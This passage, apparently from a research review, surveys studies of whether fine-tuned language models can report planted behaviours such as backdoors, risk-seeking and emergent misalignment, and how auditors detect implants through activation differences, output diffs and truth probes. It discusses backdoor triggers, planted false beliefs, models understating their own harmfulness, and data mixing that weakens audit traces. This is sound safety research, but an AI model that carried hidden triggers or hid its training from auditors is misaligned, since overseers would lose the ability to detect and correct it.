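| Risky choices | Which do you prefer: risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% | 85% |
| Make Me Say, target "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, target "spring" | The same kind of question | 68% | 56% |

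The Make Me Say result is impressive because random guessing among the ten words would be right only 10% of the time, and general knowledge gives no reason to favor "ring". The other two scores are harder to judge because Bozoukov and colleagues don't report the same models' answers before fine-tuning. A separate test gives a rough baseline. When they steered models with directions learned for a different behavior from the one asked about, the models described themselves as risk-seeking about 10% of the time and as writing insecure code about 20%. The high scores therefore reflect the particular behavior trained rather than a general willingness to admit to something bad.

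Betley and colleagues also tested whether a model would report having a backdoor, meaning that it behaves differently when a trigger appears in the prompt. One model made risky choices when the trigger was present and safe choices otherwise. This result has proved harder to reproduce. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on the same task. It learned the conditional behavior almost perfectly, but its answers about having a backdoor were less accurate than those of the original model.

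Naming the trigger is harder still. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) attributes this to the reversal curse, the tendency of models that learn "A is B" to fail at "B is A". A backdoored model learns to go from trigger to behavior, but to answer a question about the trigger, it must go the other way. One remedy, which Betley and colleagues also proposed, is to add training examples with the questions and answers swapped. *From Poisoned to Aware* tested this on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and found it unreliable, possibly because small models lack the necessary reasoning ability.

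Treutlein and colleagues' models did not have this difficulty with functions. They could work out an input from an output after training only on examples that went from input to output. The researchers suggest that this is because models learn to invert simple functions during their original training. A trigger is an arbitrary string, so models have no comparable earlier training to rely on.

### Two readings of a correct self-description

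A model trained on risky choices might call itself risk-seeking because it has some access to its own tendencies, or because training pushed it toward the concept of risk, which then affects everything it writes, including descriptions of itself. Plunkett and colleagues similarly distinguish between introspective access to a tendency and a habit of self-description instilled by the same training.

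*Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes the first view and argues that the result requires privileged access to the model's own internals. It cites Wang, Engels and colleagues' finding that a model describes itself as risk-seeking even when training can change only one direction added to its activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues take this as evidence that training simply moves the model toward a general concept. Both explanations predict the finding, so it doesn't favor either one.

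*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that the prompt alone doesn't reveal, and the model must represent something about its own representations, not merely use them. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold could be right every time without any real self-monitoring. A shift toward risk meets the first condition, because nothing in the prompt mentions the training, but it gives no evidence of the second.

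Which reading is correct matters in practice. If a self-description depends on the model's actual tendency, it should stay accurate for unusual behaviors and change when the behavior changes. If it depends on a general concept, it should fail when no existing concept fits the behavior, and it could stop matching what the model does.

**Random preferences.** Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing which condo to buy. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 choices per character but never the weights. The researchers used the models' later choices to estimate the weights they had actually learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute.

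The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For the same models before training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. A push toward a single concept can't explain it either, because no everyday idea combines a dislike of high ceilings with a mild taste for natural light. But training could have stored a separate description of each character's tastes alongside the choices. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. The models were also answering as Macbeth, so their reports could reflect knowledge of a character as much as of themselves.

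*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and tested the models throughout training. After 1,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe their choices, and two ended up with descriptions somewhat opposite to their behavior. The long delay did not appear in Gemma 4. There, a 31-billion-parameter model described itself accurately, but a much smaller one did not.

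A model can therefore learn a behavior thoroughly without being able to describe it. Whether it can describe the behavior seems to depend partly on which layers are trained. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model described its preferences much better when training changed only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Wang, Engels and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma 3 12B, which could state hidden functions after training in a single early layer but almost never after training in all layers.

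Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether accurate reports and choices have a common cause inside the model. They built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair described itself accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate models and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This is evidence against the idea that an accurate model's reports are based on a stored description unrelated to its choices, but a conceptual shift remains possible, since it would also be a common cause of reports and choices.

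**Steering toward risk.** Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether one concept of risk controls both what a model does and how it describes itself. They steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured the effects on two gambling tasks and two personality questionnaires. Steering vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking people clearly affected questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but gambling in none of 40. Vectors made from the model's own choices changed the gambling in all 16 tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires.

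The vectors made from choices also kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues applied them to the other gambling task. They seem to capture something closer to "turn over more cards" than to a taste for risk. Vectors made from direct instructions to take risks affected both choices and questionnaire answers, but lost about two-thirds of their effect on choices when the researchers removed surface cues such as a preference for larger quantities. In these models, no single concept of risk appears to control both choices and questionnaire answers. But none of the models had been fine-tuned to take risks. Fine-tuning may create a link between the two, or use one that these vectors did not capture, as it apparently did in Gemma 3 12B.

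**Asking about other AI systems.** A model may also describe itself correctly because it knows what AI assistants are usually like. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) checked for this with 12 model configurations and nine tests of behavior, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Most of this work involved no planted behavior. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated only weakly with their behavior (0.24). Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves did better (0.35). Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering.

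Ordinary self-descriptions are therefore weak evidence about a particular model. Self-descriptions of planted behaviors are better evidence, because training makes the model differ sharply from other assistants, and no general theory of AI would predict a wish to hear the word "ring". Blandfort and Pawar's comparison would still be useful for these models. If a model trained on risky choices also began to describe AI assistants in general as risk-seeking, that would support the view that a concept had influenced its answers.

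Researchers have also trained models to describe themselves more accurately, with mixed results. After Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. The models also reported more accurately on preferences they had before any fine-tuning. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behavior and found narrow gains that did not carry over from one kind of behavior to another. The training also changed the models' behavior, so a model's new self-description partly described its behavior before the training.

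### Do misaligned models know that they are misaligned?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it harmful on unrelated topics. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It allows a harder test of self-description, because the model has to describe a tendency that its training examples did not show directly.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage, they scored how harmful each model's replies were, using the worst of ten replies to each question, and how the model described itself when asked, for example,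 whether it was good or evil. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Models, averaged over three sizes | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.79, which Vaugrante and colleagues take as evidence of self-awareness. But the trivia models' self-ratings recovered much further than their behavior did, mostly because the two smaller models rated themselves as largely harmless again while their replies were still often harmful. Anyone who used the self-ratings to judge the second round of training would have overestimated how well it worked.

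Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, then had each model choose which of two described AI systems it resembled, one aligned and one misaligned. Models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned system 96–100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet these three gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions, respectively, when the researchers again counted the worst of ten replies.

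The same split appeared when the researchers showed each model two replies, one of them its own, and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own reply 99% of the time when that reply was very harmful. The insecure-code model picked its own reply 97% of the time when it was harmless and only 14% of the time when it was very harmful.

Weckauff and colleagues point out that even the models that describe themselves accurately could do so without access to their internal states. If fine-tuning has taught a model to play a malicious assistant, it may call itself misaligned simply because such a character would. But this explanation, like the idea of a general shift toward harm, predicts that the legal and security models should call themselves misaligned too. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data strengthens the traits behind harmful behavior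 without much affecting those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis of the models' activations, the directions for harmful behavior and for self-rated harm were nearly at right angles in every model, which is consistent with this suggestion.

How well a model can describe itself may also depend on how broad the question is. Bozoukov and colleagues trained a coding version of Qwen 2.5 32B to write insecure code, and it correctly described its code as insecure more than 80% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code model, built on the general version, never recognized itself in the description of a misaligned AI. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and questions, but it suggests that a model may be able to describe the habit it was trained on without recognizing the wider change that came with it.

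## What each kind of training changes in the activations

Fine-tuning on risky choices changes both how a model chooses and how it describes itself, so it must change something inside the model that affects both. In several experiments, the change is roughly a single vector added to the model's activations, even when it reads unrelated text. Most of this evidence comes from models trained on behavior. Separate work, mainly on models trained on documents, found easily readable traces of the training in the activations, but these may reveal only the documents' topic.

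### Training that acts like a steering vector

A LoRA correction of rank r adds the following to a layer's output:

s · [ (v₁·x) u₁ + (v₂·x) u₂ + … + (vᵣ·x) uᵣ ]

Here x is the layer's input, each uᵢ is a column of U, and each vᵢ is a row of V. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that every term has the form of conditional steering. The vector uᵢ gives the direction, and vᵢ·x sets how strongly the layer pushes in that direction for a given input. If one direction dominates and its strength hardly varies across inputs, the correction amounts to a steering vector.

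A rank-64 correction could write in 64 directions, so it need not behave this way. Wang, Engels and colleagues examined what such corrections do in Gemma 3 12B. They trained models on risky or safe choices, on a version of that task with a backdoor, and on the hidden cities and functions from *Connecting the Dots*. They confined the correction to one layer to make it easier to study. The best layer was the 22nd for risk, the 15th for a model that had to identify Tokyo, and the 2nd for the function 3x + 2.

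They then ran each model on one of its training examples and on a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. For the last 20 tokens of each text, they recorded the vector that the correction added. They compared these 40 vectors by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For all tasks except the backdoor, where they don't report it, nearly all of the 780 pairs had an absolute value close to 1. The correction was writing along the same line whether the model was choosing between gambles or reading naval history. But because the comparison ignores signs and lengths, it doesn't show that the model adds the same amount everywhere.

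In a stricter test, Wang, Engels and colleagues replaced the correction with a vector of fixed size. They extracted it from the recorded vectors, either by averaging them or by taking their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. On the function task, these fixed vectors matched the full correction in early layers, but they were less consistent and generalized worse overall. The researchers also trained steering vectors from scratch, without LoRA. Except on the backdoor task, these were at least as good as LoRA at producing correct statements about the hidden value or the model's own tendency.

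All this fits the hypothesis that training pushes the model toward a concept it already has, but the support is uneven. Under the logit lens, the top tokens for the vector from a model trained on safe choices included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce", but also the unrelated "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo instead gave fragments such as "teger" and "URI".

Retraining on the same function with different random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another, which suggests that training does not always find one existing concept. The researchers also built the most obvious candidate vector by subtracting the average activation for a codename from the average activation for the real name, such as "London". This vector also worked in early layers, but the learned vectors barely resembled it. Many directions can evidently have the same effect, perhaps because each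 has a small useful component and a large irrelevant one. A probe that detects the vector in one copy of a model might therefore miss it in another copy trained on the same data.

For cities and functions, the steering vectors trained from scratch acted only on the codename's tokens. A fact planted this way changes nothing when the codename is absent, so a search that uses unrelated text can't find it. The LoRA corrections for the same tasks did leave a trace in the Trafalgar passage, although the trace for Tokyo was unreadable.

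In the backdoor task, the model had to choose the risky option only when a trigger was present. A single vector, added at the last token before the answer, produced this conditional behavior almost perfectly. This is surprising because the vector is the same in every prompt, whether or not the trigger is there. The vector probably works through attention, which lets a token draw information from earlier tokens. The model compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to decide where to draw from. The added vector may change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key, which would bring in information that favors risk only when the trigger is present.

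To test this explanation, Wang, Engels and colleagues restored the last token's original queries in every layer, and the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary. If the explanation is right, the vector mostly encodes which tokens to attend to, and decoding it may not reveal anything about risk. Because these models couldn't report their backdoor, the task doesn't show whether a fixed vector can produce that kind of self-knowledge.

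### One direction for each behavior

A rank-1 correction can write in only one direction, so the remaining question is whether its strength has to change with the input. Bozoukov and colleagues, whose rank-1 models described their own behavior nearly as well as models with corrections in every layer, tested this by using fixed vectors instead. They extracted one from each fine-tuned model as the first principal component of the differences it made at 20 tokens. They trained another directly, by finding the vector h that minimizes

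L(h) = −log P(Y | X; h)

where X is a training prompt, Y is the desired completion and P is the model's probability with h added to its activations. The table sets both vectors beside the rank-1 results, again as the share of correct self-descriptions.

| Trained behavior | Rank-1 correction | Extracted vector | Directly trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 76% | 87% |
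| Make Me Say, target "ring" | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, target "spring" | 56% | 53% | 61% |

The extracted vector produces slightly less of the self-description on insecure code, but the directly trained vector shows no loss on any task. Adding a fixed vector to the activations is therefore enough to produce self-description, even of a goal as specific as getting the user to say "ring".

To test whether different behaviors use the same direction, Bozoukov and colleagues trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter coding model on risky choices and another on insecure code. They obtained three directions from each copy. The nine cosine similarities between the two sets ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and they take this as evidence that each domain has its own representation.

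These numbers are hard to interpret by themselves. In a space of about 5,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around ±0.014, so −0.27 is small but well beyond chance. Dissimilar vectors also don't necessarily encode different content, since Wang, Engels and colleagues got dissimilar vectors for the same function.

Bozoukov and colleagues also removed from each risk vector its component along an insecure-code vector, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking 92–100% of the time. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of vector differ in content, because the removal changes the risk vector very little. Even when the cosine between the two vectors is −0.27, about 96% of the risk vector's length remains. Stronger evidence is that a vector learned for one behavior rarely made the model claim the other.

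There may therefore be no single "self-knowledge" direction for a probe to find. An auditor who trained a probe on models that know they take risks couldn't expect it to flag a model that knows it writes insecure code. The auditor would have to guess in advance what the model knows about itself. This applies only to what training adds. The original model could already have a general ability to describe itself, which subtracting one model from the other would remove.

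Some behaviors seem to share a direction in the activations. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites work in which models misaligned by different training data developed similar representations of misalignment, and a direction taken from one model could remove the misalignment from others. The paper's method uses a direction that separates mentioning a behavior in English from carrying it out. Weckauff and colleagues likewise found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful behavior and self-rated harm. A probe could therefore detect a behavior without detecting whether the model can report it, or the reverse.

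### Reading a trace in unrelated text

If fine-tuning pushes activations in the same direction on almost any text, an auditor can look for the push without knowing which prompts would reveal the planted content. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this into a method called the Activation Difference Lens. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and calculate, for each of the first five token positions j,

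δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) · Σₙ [ h_ft,j(xₙ) − h_base,j(xₙ) ]

where xₙ is a passage, N is the number of passages, and h_ft and h_base are the two models' activations at the middle layer. Changes that depend on the passage tend to cancel out, leaving whatever fine-tuning added to all of them.

The researchers decode this average difference with the logit lens and a related tool, Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever that activation represents. The choice of words in the prompt affects the result, so the researchers use three sets of words and keep only the tokens that appear with all three.

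They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding α·δ̄ⱼ at every token, using the largest α that keeps the text coherent. In one test, they prompt for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model trained on false baking facts writes something like a scientific baking manual, and one trained on risky financial advice begins urging the reader to triple their risk.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty were SDF models, made by planting each of five sets of false facts separately in four models. Another six had trained on bad medical, sports or financial advice and become more broadly misaligned. Six had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and one had become fond of cats by training on sequences of numbers. On average, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending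 on the kind of model.

The researchers tested whether an auditor could use these results by giving them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asking it what each model had been trained for. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic or objective, and a grade of 4 required details.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
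|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 prompts to the models | 91% of models | 30% |
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no lens results | 39% | 1% |

The advantage was even larger with a weaker agent that did not reason before answering, which scored 97% with the lens results and five prompts, compared with 12% with 50 prompts alone. Prompting worked well only on the secret-word models, whose responses explicitly revealed that they were playing a guessing game.

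#### Why the trace is there

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its error on all of them by always favoring text about cakes, much as the shared number r in the gambling example helped with every gamble. This bias doesn't raise the training error because no document is about anything else.

They tested this by removing the trace. While the fine-tuned model read a text, they replaced its activation h_ft with

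P·h_base + (I − P)·h_ft, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

This intervention restores the original model's value along the direction δ̄ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For three small models, it raised the error on the fine-tuning documents, so the trace had been improving predictions there. On ordinary web text, it lowered the error for a Qwen and a Llama model, so the trace had been making their predictions worse. The error did not fall for the Gemma model, possibly because fine-tuning had changed that model so much that restoring part of an old activation was itself disruptive.

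Overfitting also explains why mixing in other data weakens the trace. The researchers kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web pages. Even 4,000 pages clearly weakened the trace. In a small Llama model, they reduced it to the baseline, though belief in the planted facts also fell. With equal numbers of documents and pages, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. Slocum and colleagues use that ratio in their standard recipe, so the lens works best on SDF models made without this usual precaution.

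A trace that looks weaker through this lens may still be detectable by other methods. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' outputs instead of their middle layers. The method lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each token of some web text, then finds the tokens that appear on these lists most often. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio up to two web pages per document. In later comparisons, mixing didn't reliably hide a planted behavior.

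Minder and colleagues found little or nothing when they used the lens on ordinary chat training, which covers many topics. Anything a chat model has learned about its users from broad training may therefore leave no trace of this kind. The agent still found the narrow objective about as well as before when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with its original pretrained version, a difference that also includes all of the model's chat training.

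### The planted knowledge or the topic of the text?

Finding "cake" in an activation difference shows that a model has trained on text about cakes, but not that it believes cakes bake at 450°F. The headline figure of 91% mostly reflects success at identifying the topic. For SDF models, a grade of 2 required only the rough topic. In the grading instructions' example, "business strategy" would be enough for documents about why Mercedes's productivity rose.

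*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) graded the lens more strictly on the same 20 SDF models. Topic words alone could earn at most 2 out of 5, and a 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. The lens averaged 2.42, and for most of these models its output revealed the subject but few of the planted facts.

The facts were nevertheless recoverable. Brzozowski and colleagues let each model continue a nearly empty text, such as "The" or "In", without the usual chat format. At each step, they chose the next token from scores proportional to

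(1 + β) · log p_ft − β · log p_base

where p_ft and p_base are the fine-tuned and original models' probabilities. With β = 1, this favors tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. From 50 such continuations, an agent recovered enough specific facts to average at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models. So the lens's vague results can't mean that these models had picked up only a topic. The details were there, but the average difference at the middle layer did not reveal them.

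Reproducing an exact detail such as "450°F" is not quite evidence of knowledge, because a model can memorize its documents without using what is in them. The models that recited the dispatchers' charter but ignored it showed this. The continuations also contained things that nobody meant to plant. In every set of models, a Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing, as a baking researcher, the chair of a drug committee or an expert on ancient concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had generated the name and reused it. She appears in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the five topics. For baking, she appears in only 0.5% of the documents but about half of the continuations, so frequency in the output is a poor guide to frequency in the training text. An auditor who didn't know what the researchers had planted could not tell that she was included by accident.

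Kocher and colleagues found similar traces of the training documents. They grouped the tokens that fine-tuning had favored in a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, and one group consisted almost entirely of all-caps fragments of the documents' headings. In another model, trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, "chocolate" ranked high. One of those beliefs was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. An auditor could identify the right subject from this token, but not what the model had been trained to believe about it.

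#### Controls that share the topic

The best way to separate the two possibilities is to train another model on the same subject without the planted content. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) did this for backdoors. Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Compared against these controls, two apparent detections turned out to be false. In one, a method ranked the trigger near the top of its list for the backdoored model, but ranked it just as high for the control. The method had detected that the model learned to recognize the trigger in prompts, not how the model would respond to it.

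A matching control for the cake models would be trained on the same number of documents about baking, but with the correct temperature. Tokens such as "cake" should then appear in both models, and only tokens that distinguish the false version from the true one would count as signs of the planted fact. For Model A, the control documents could describe the assistant's users as men. Both sets of documents would discuss users and gender, so the word "gender" would not show which description a model had learned. The test would be whether the lens shows tokens related to women in one model and men in the other.

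Model B's activation difference would be less ambiguous than those of document-trained models. If "woman" came up in it, the model couldn't have copied the word from a statement about the user. The answers might still contain words that occur more often in text about women, such as "dress", so a control would still be useful.

The cat-loving model is the clearest case of this kind. It was trained only on numbers generated by a model that liked cats, and the preference carried over. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the fondness for cats from the lens results alone. The training data never mentions cats, so the trace can't reflect its topic, and the lens can pick up a disposition that the data doesn't state, at least in this one model.

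### Where the two kinds of training can be compared

Both kinds of training can leave a direction in the activations that appears on unrelated text. The table shows how much of the evidence concerns the planted content itself.

| Models | Training text | What researchers found in the activations | Is it more than the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 SDF models | Documents stating false facts | The subject, and occasionally a fact | Mostly no |
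| 6 models trained on bad advice | Chats giving the advice | The subject, and in 3 of 6 cases signs of bad data or odd behavior from the lens alone | Partly |
| 1 cat-loving model | Numbers | A fondness for cats | Yes |
| Model trained on safe choices | Choices with no label | Words such as "cautious" | Yes |
| Model trained on distances from Tokyo | Distances and directions | A consistent direction that the logit lens can't decode | Unknown |

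Behavior left a more meaningful trace than description in these models, but at least part of the difference seems to come from the content of the training and not its form. Most of the SDF models contain facts about the world, while most of the others contain dispositions. A tendency toward caution affects many kinds of text and may have a convenient direction and a matching word, whereas a false oven temperature matters in very few contexts. The Tokyo model, which had to learn a fact from behavior, gave the least readable vector of all.

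The measurements also differ. Wang, Engels and colleagues compared the vectors added at individual tokens and found that they lay along one line. Minder and colleagues took averages, which can be computed however much the individual vectors vary, so their results don't establish that SDF acts like a constant steering vector. Running the token-by-token comparison on SDF models would show whether it does, ideally with corrections in the same layer and of the same rank as in the behavior-trained models.

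Even within the Activation Difference Lens study, the grades aren't comparable across kinds of model. An agent could get a 2 on a misaligned model by naming either the subject or the bad advice, but on an SDF model it had to name the subject. The mixing experiments are also hard to compare because they added different material to the training data. Adding unrelated chats to the bad-advice data weakened the trace but left it useful, and the models stayed misaligned. Mixing the SDF data with an equal amount of web pages left the agents with little useful information. Behavioral training may leave a more durable trace, or chats may dilute a trace less than web pages do.

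Wang, Bau and Wallace found that how well the logit lens reveals a planted behavior varies with how much general ability the model has kept. They also found that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one of two replies, keeps the model closer to the original than ordinary fine-tuning on examples does. So if the logit lens works better on an SDF model than on a transcript-trained one, or the reverse, the cause could be that one training method damaged general ability more, even if both models hold the same content in the same form.

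Szablewski and colleagues come closest to a like-for-like comparison. They start mainly from OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data is public, and separately vary the training method and whether the quirk data is mixed with an equal amount of other data. But their quirks are a preference for Italian food, a habit of bringing up submarines and false facts about baking, none of which is knowledge about the model itself or its user. The missing experiment for that kind of knowledge would plant the same fact, such as the users' gender, in two copies of one model, using documents for one and answers for the other. The trained copies would have to act on the fact equally often, and each would need a control trained on text about the same topic that doesn't convey the fact.

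## What probes read from each kind of implant

An activation difference can show what a model's training text was about, but it rarely shows whether the model accepts the planted claim. Truth probes test this more directly. Researchers train a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones, then apply it to the model's activations on "cakes bake at 450°F" to see whether it classifies the sentence as true. Some check like this is necessary even after SDF. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that training on documents doesn't guarantee belief, and that finding out whether it worked takes the same methods as finding out what any other model believes.

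### How firmly a model holds a planted fact

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them by plausibility. Nine are egregious, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Five are subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. Five are invented events from shortly before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. In one, the golfer Dustin Johnson turns down an offer from the LIV tour in 2022. The last five are invented events after the cutoff, which nothing in the original training data could contradict.

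They compared SDF with two methods that require less compute. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. Mechanistic editing changes selected weights so that the model associates a subject with a new object, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" with "450°F". Because this method handles only simple associations, they broke each universe context into single-sentence edits.

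Both prompting and SDF led models to use the planted facts in indirectly related work, such as writing code for a smart oven, although egregious facts worked less well. Mechanistic editing often planted one aspect of a fact without the rest. When challenged, prompted models often gave up the planted fact, while SDF models mostly kept it. The challenges were a warning that the model's fine-tuning had contained something false, a request to find errors in a text that assumed the planted fact, and four turns of counterargument from another model. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference to SDF models.

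Egregious facts were again the exception. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. Whether that model believes the law depends on the question, and a probe that uses only one kind of question could miss this.

### Standard truth probes

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 true and false statements about which categories real things belong to, such as that an airline is a company or that it is a plant. None of the statements concerned a planted fact. For a statement x, the probe's score is T(x) = w·h + b, where h is the activation at the statement's last token in layer 35. A positive score means "true". They then turned multiple-choice questions about each planted fact into pairs of statements, one giving the planted answer and one the real answer. An implant counted as successful on a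 question only if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the real answer as false. Classifying each statement independently at random would produce this result a quarter of the time.

Low probe accuracy therefore suggests that the implant worked. As Slocum and colleagues explain, a probe that misclassifies the statements suggests that the model believes what it was taught, while one that still classifies them correctly suggests that the model "knows" the truth even if it says otherwise.

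By this measure, SDF and prompting both succeeded with most facts outside the egregious class, and mechanistic editing did poorly. The prompting result is a reason for caution about the method, because prompted models often abandoned the fact when challenged, yet the standard probe classified their planted statements as true, much as it did for SDF models. Slocum and colleagues could separate the two by running the probe with the warning about false training in the system prompt, which lowered the scores of prompted facts more than those of SDF facts.

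The format of the statements also matters. When the researchers replaced multiple-choice answers with ordinary chat replies, the probe showed a more moderate effect for SDF. It also often misclassified replies from the original model, so it had probably transferred poorly to the new format. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found better transfer when it applied probes trained on plain text to statements in chat format. Their AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, was 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on a smaller Qwen model, compared with 0.5 for chance.

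The same paper cautions that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. This is a particular problem for SDF, since training on 40,000 documents that assert a claim is bound to raise the probability the model assigns to that claim.

### Why implausible facts remain distinguishable

A standard probe can show that a planted claim resembles true statements more than false ones, but the claim may still differ detectably from genuine knowledge. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Another 20 facts that they had not planted brought the total to 60 topics. They trained each probe on 59 topics and tested it on the one left out. They call these probes adversarial because the training looks for any direction that separates planted falsehoods from true statements.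 The planted true facts are an important control because they were taught through the same kind of documents, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing synthetic material.

The adversarial probes caught most of the false facts, whichever method had planted them. They missed only the most plausible SDF facts, namely all of the events after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. The researchers then repeated the test without the planted true facts, which let the probes also use signs of synthetic training. The probes then caught more of the events from before the cutoff but still largely missed two of them.

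The events from before the cutoff are better evidence that SDF can imitate genuine knowledge. Many of the real events after the cutoff were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The original model already tended to favor the false versions of these events, so SDF had to change its beliefs very little.

Slocum and colleagues compared the adversarial probe's direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probe relied on, and examined the 20 features that matched most strongly. Features that pushed the score toward "false" were active on conspiracy theories, wrong statements about geography, and impossible scenarios such as a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light. Features that pushed it toward "true" were active on things described as normal or typical, on cautious and traditional choices, and on the labels used in classification tasks.

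Implausible facts may stand out for two reasons. The first is that they still conflict with the model's other knowledge. Documents about an inverse cube law don't remove what the model has learned about orbits and tides, so the law may still resemble other claims that the model treats as false or hypothetical. The second is that the documents often introduce the planted fact as surprising. Words such as "unexpected" are much more common in them than in ordinary web text, and asking an SDF model whether it has any surprising beliefs often reveals the fact. A probe that detects "surprising" would therefore flag the planted fact whether or not the model believes it.

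Slocum and colleagues therefore don't treat a detectable difference as proof of disbelief. They also left ordinary web pages out of the training data for this experiment to save computation, which may have made the planted facts easier to detect. Rewriting the documents to present each fact as routine would help separate the two explanations. If the probe still detected the inverse cube law, conflict with other knowledge would be the more likely cause.

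### Writing a sentence for a disposition

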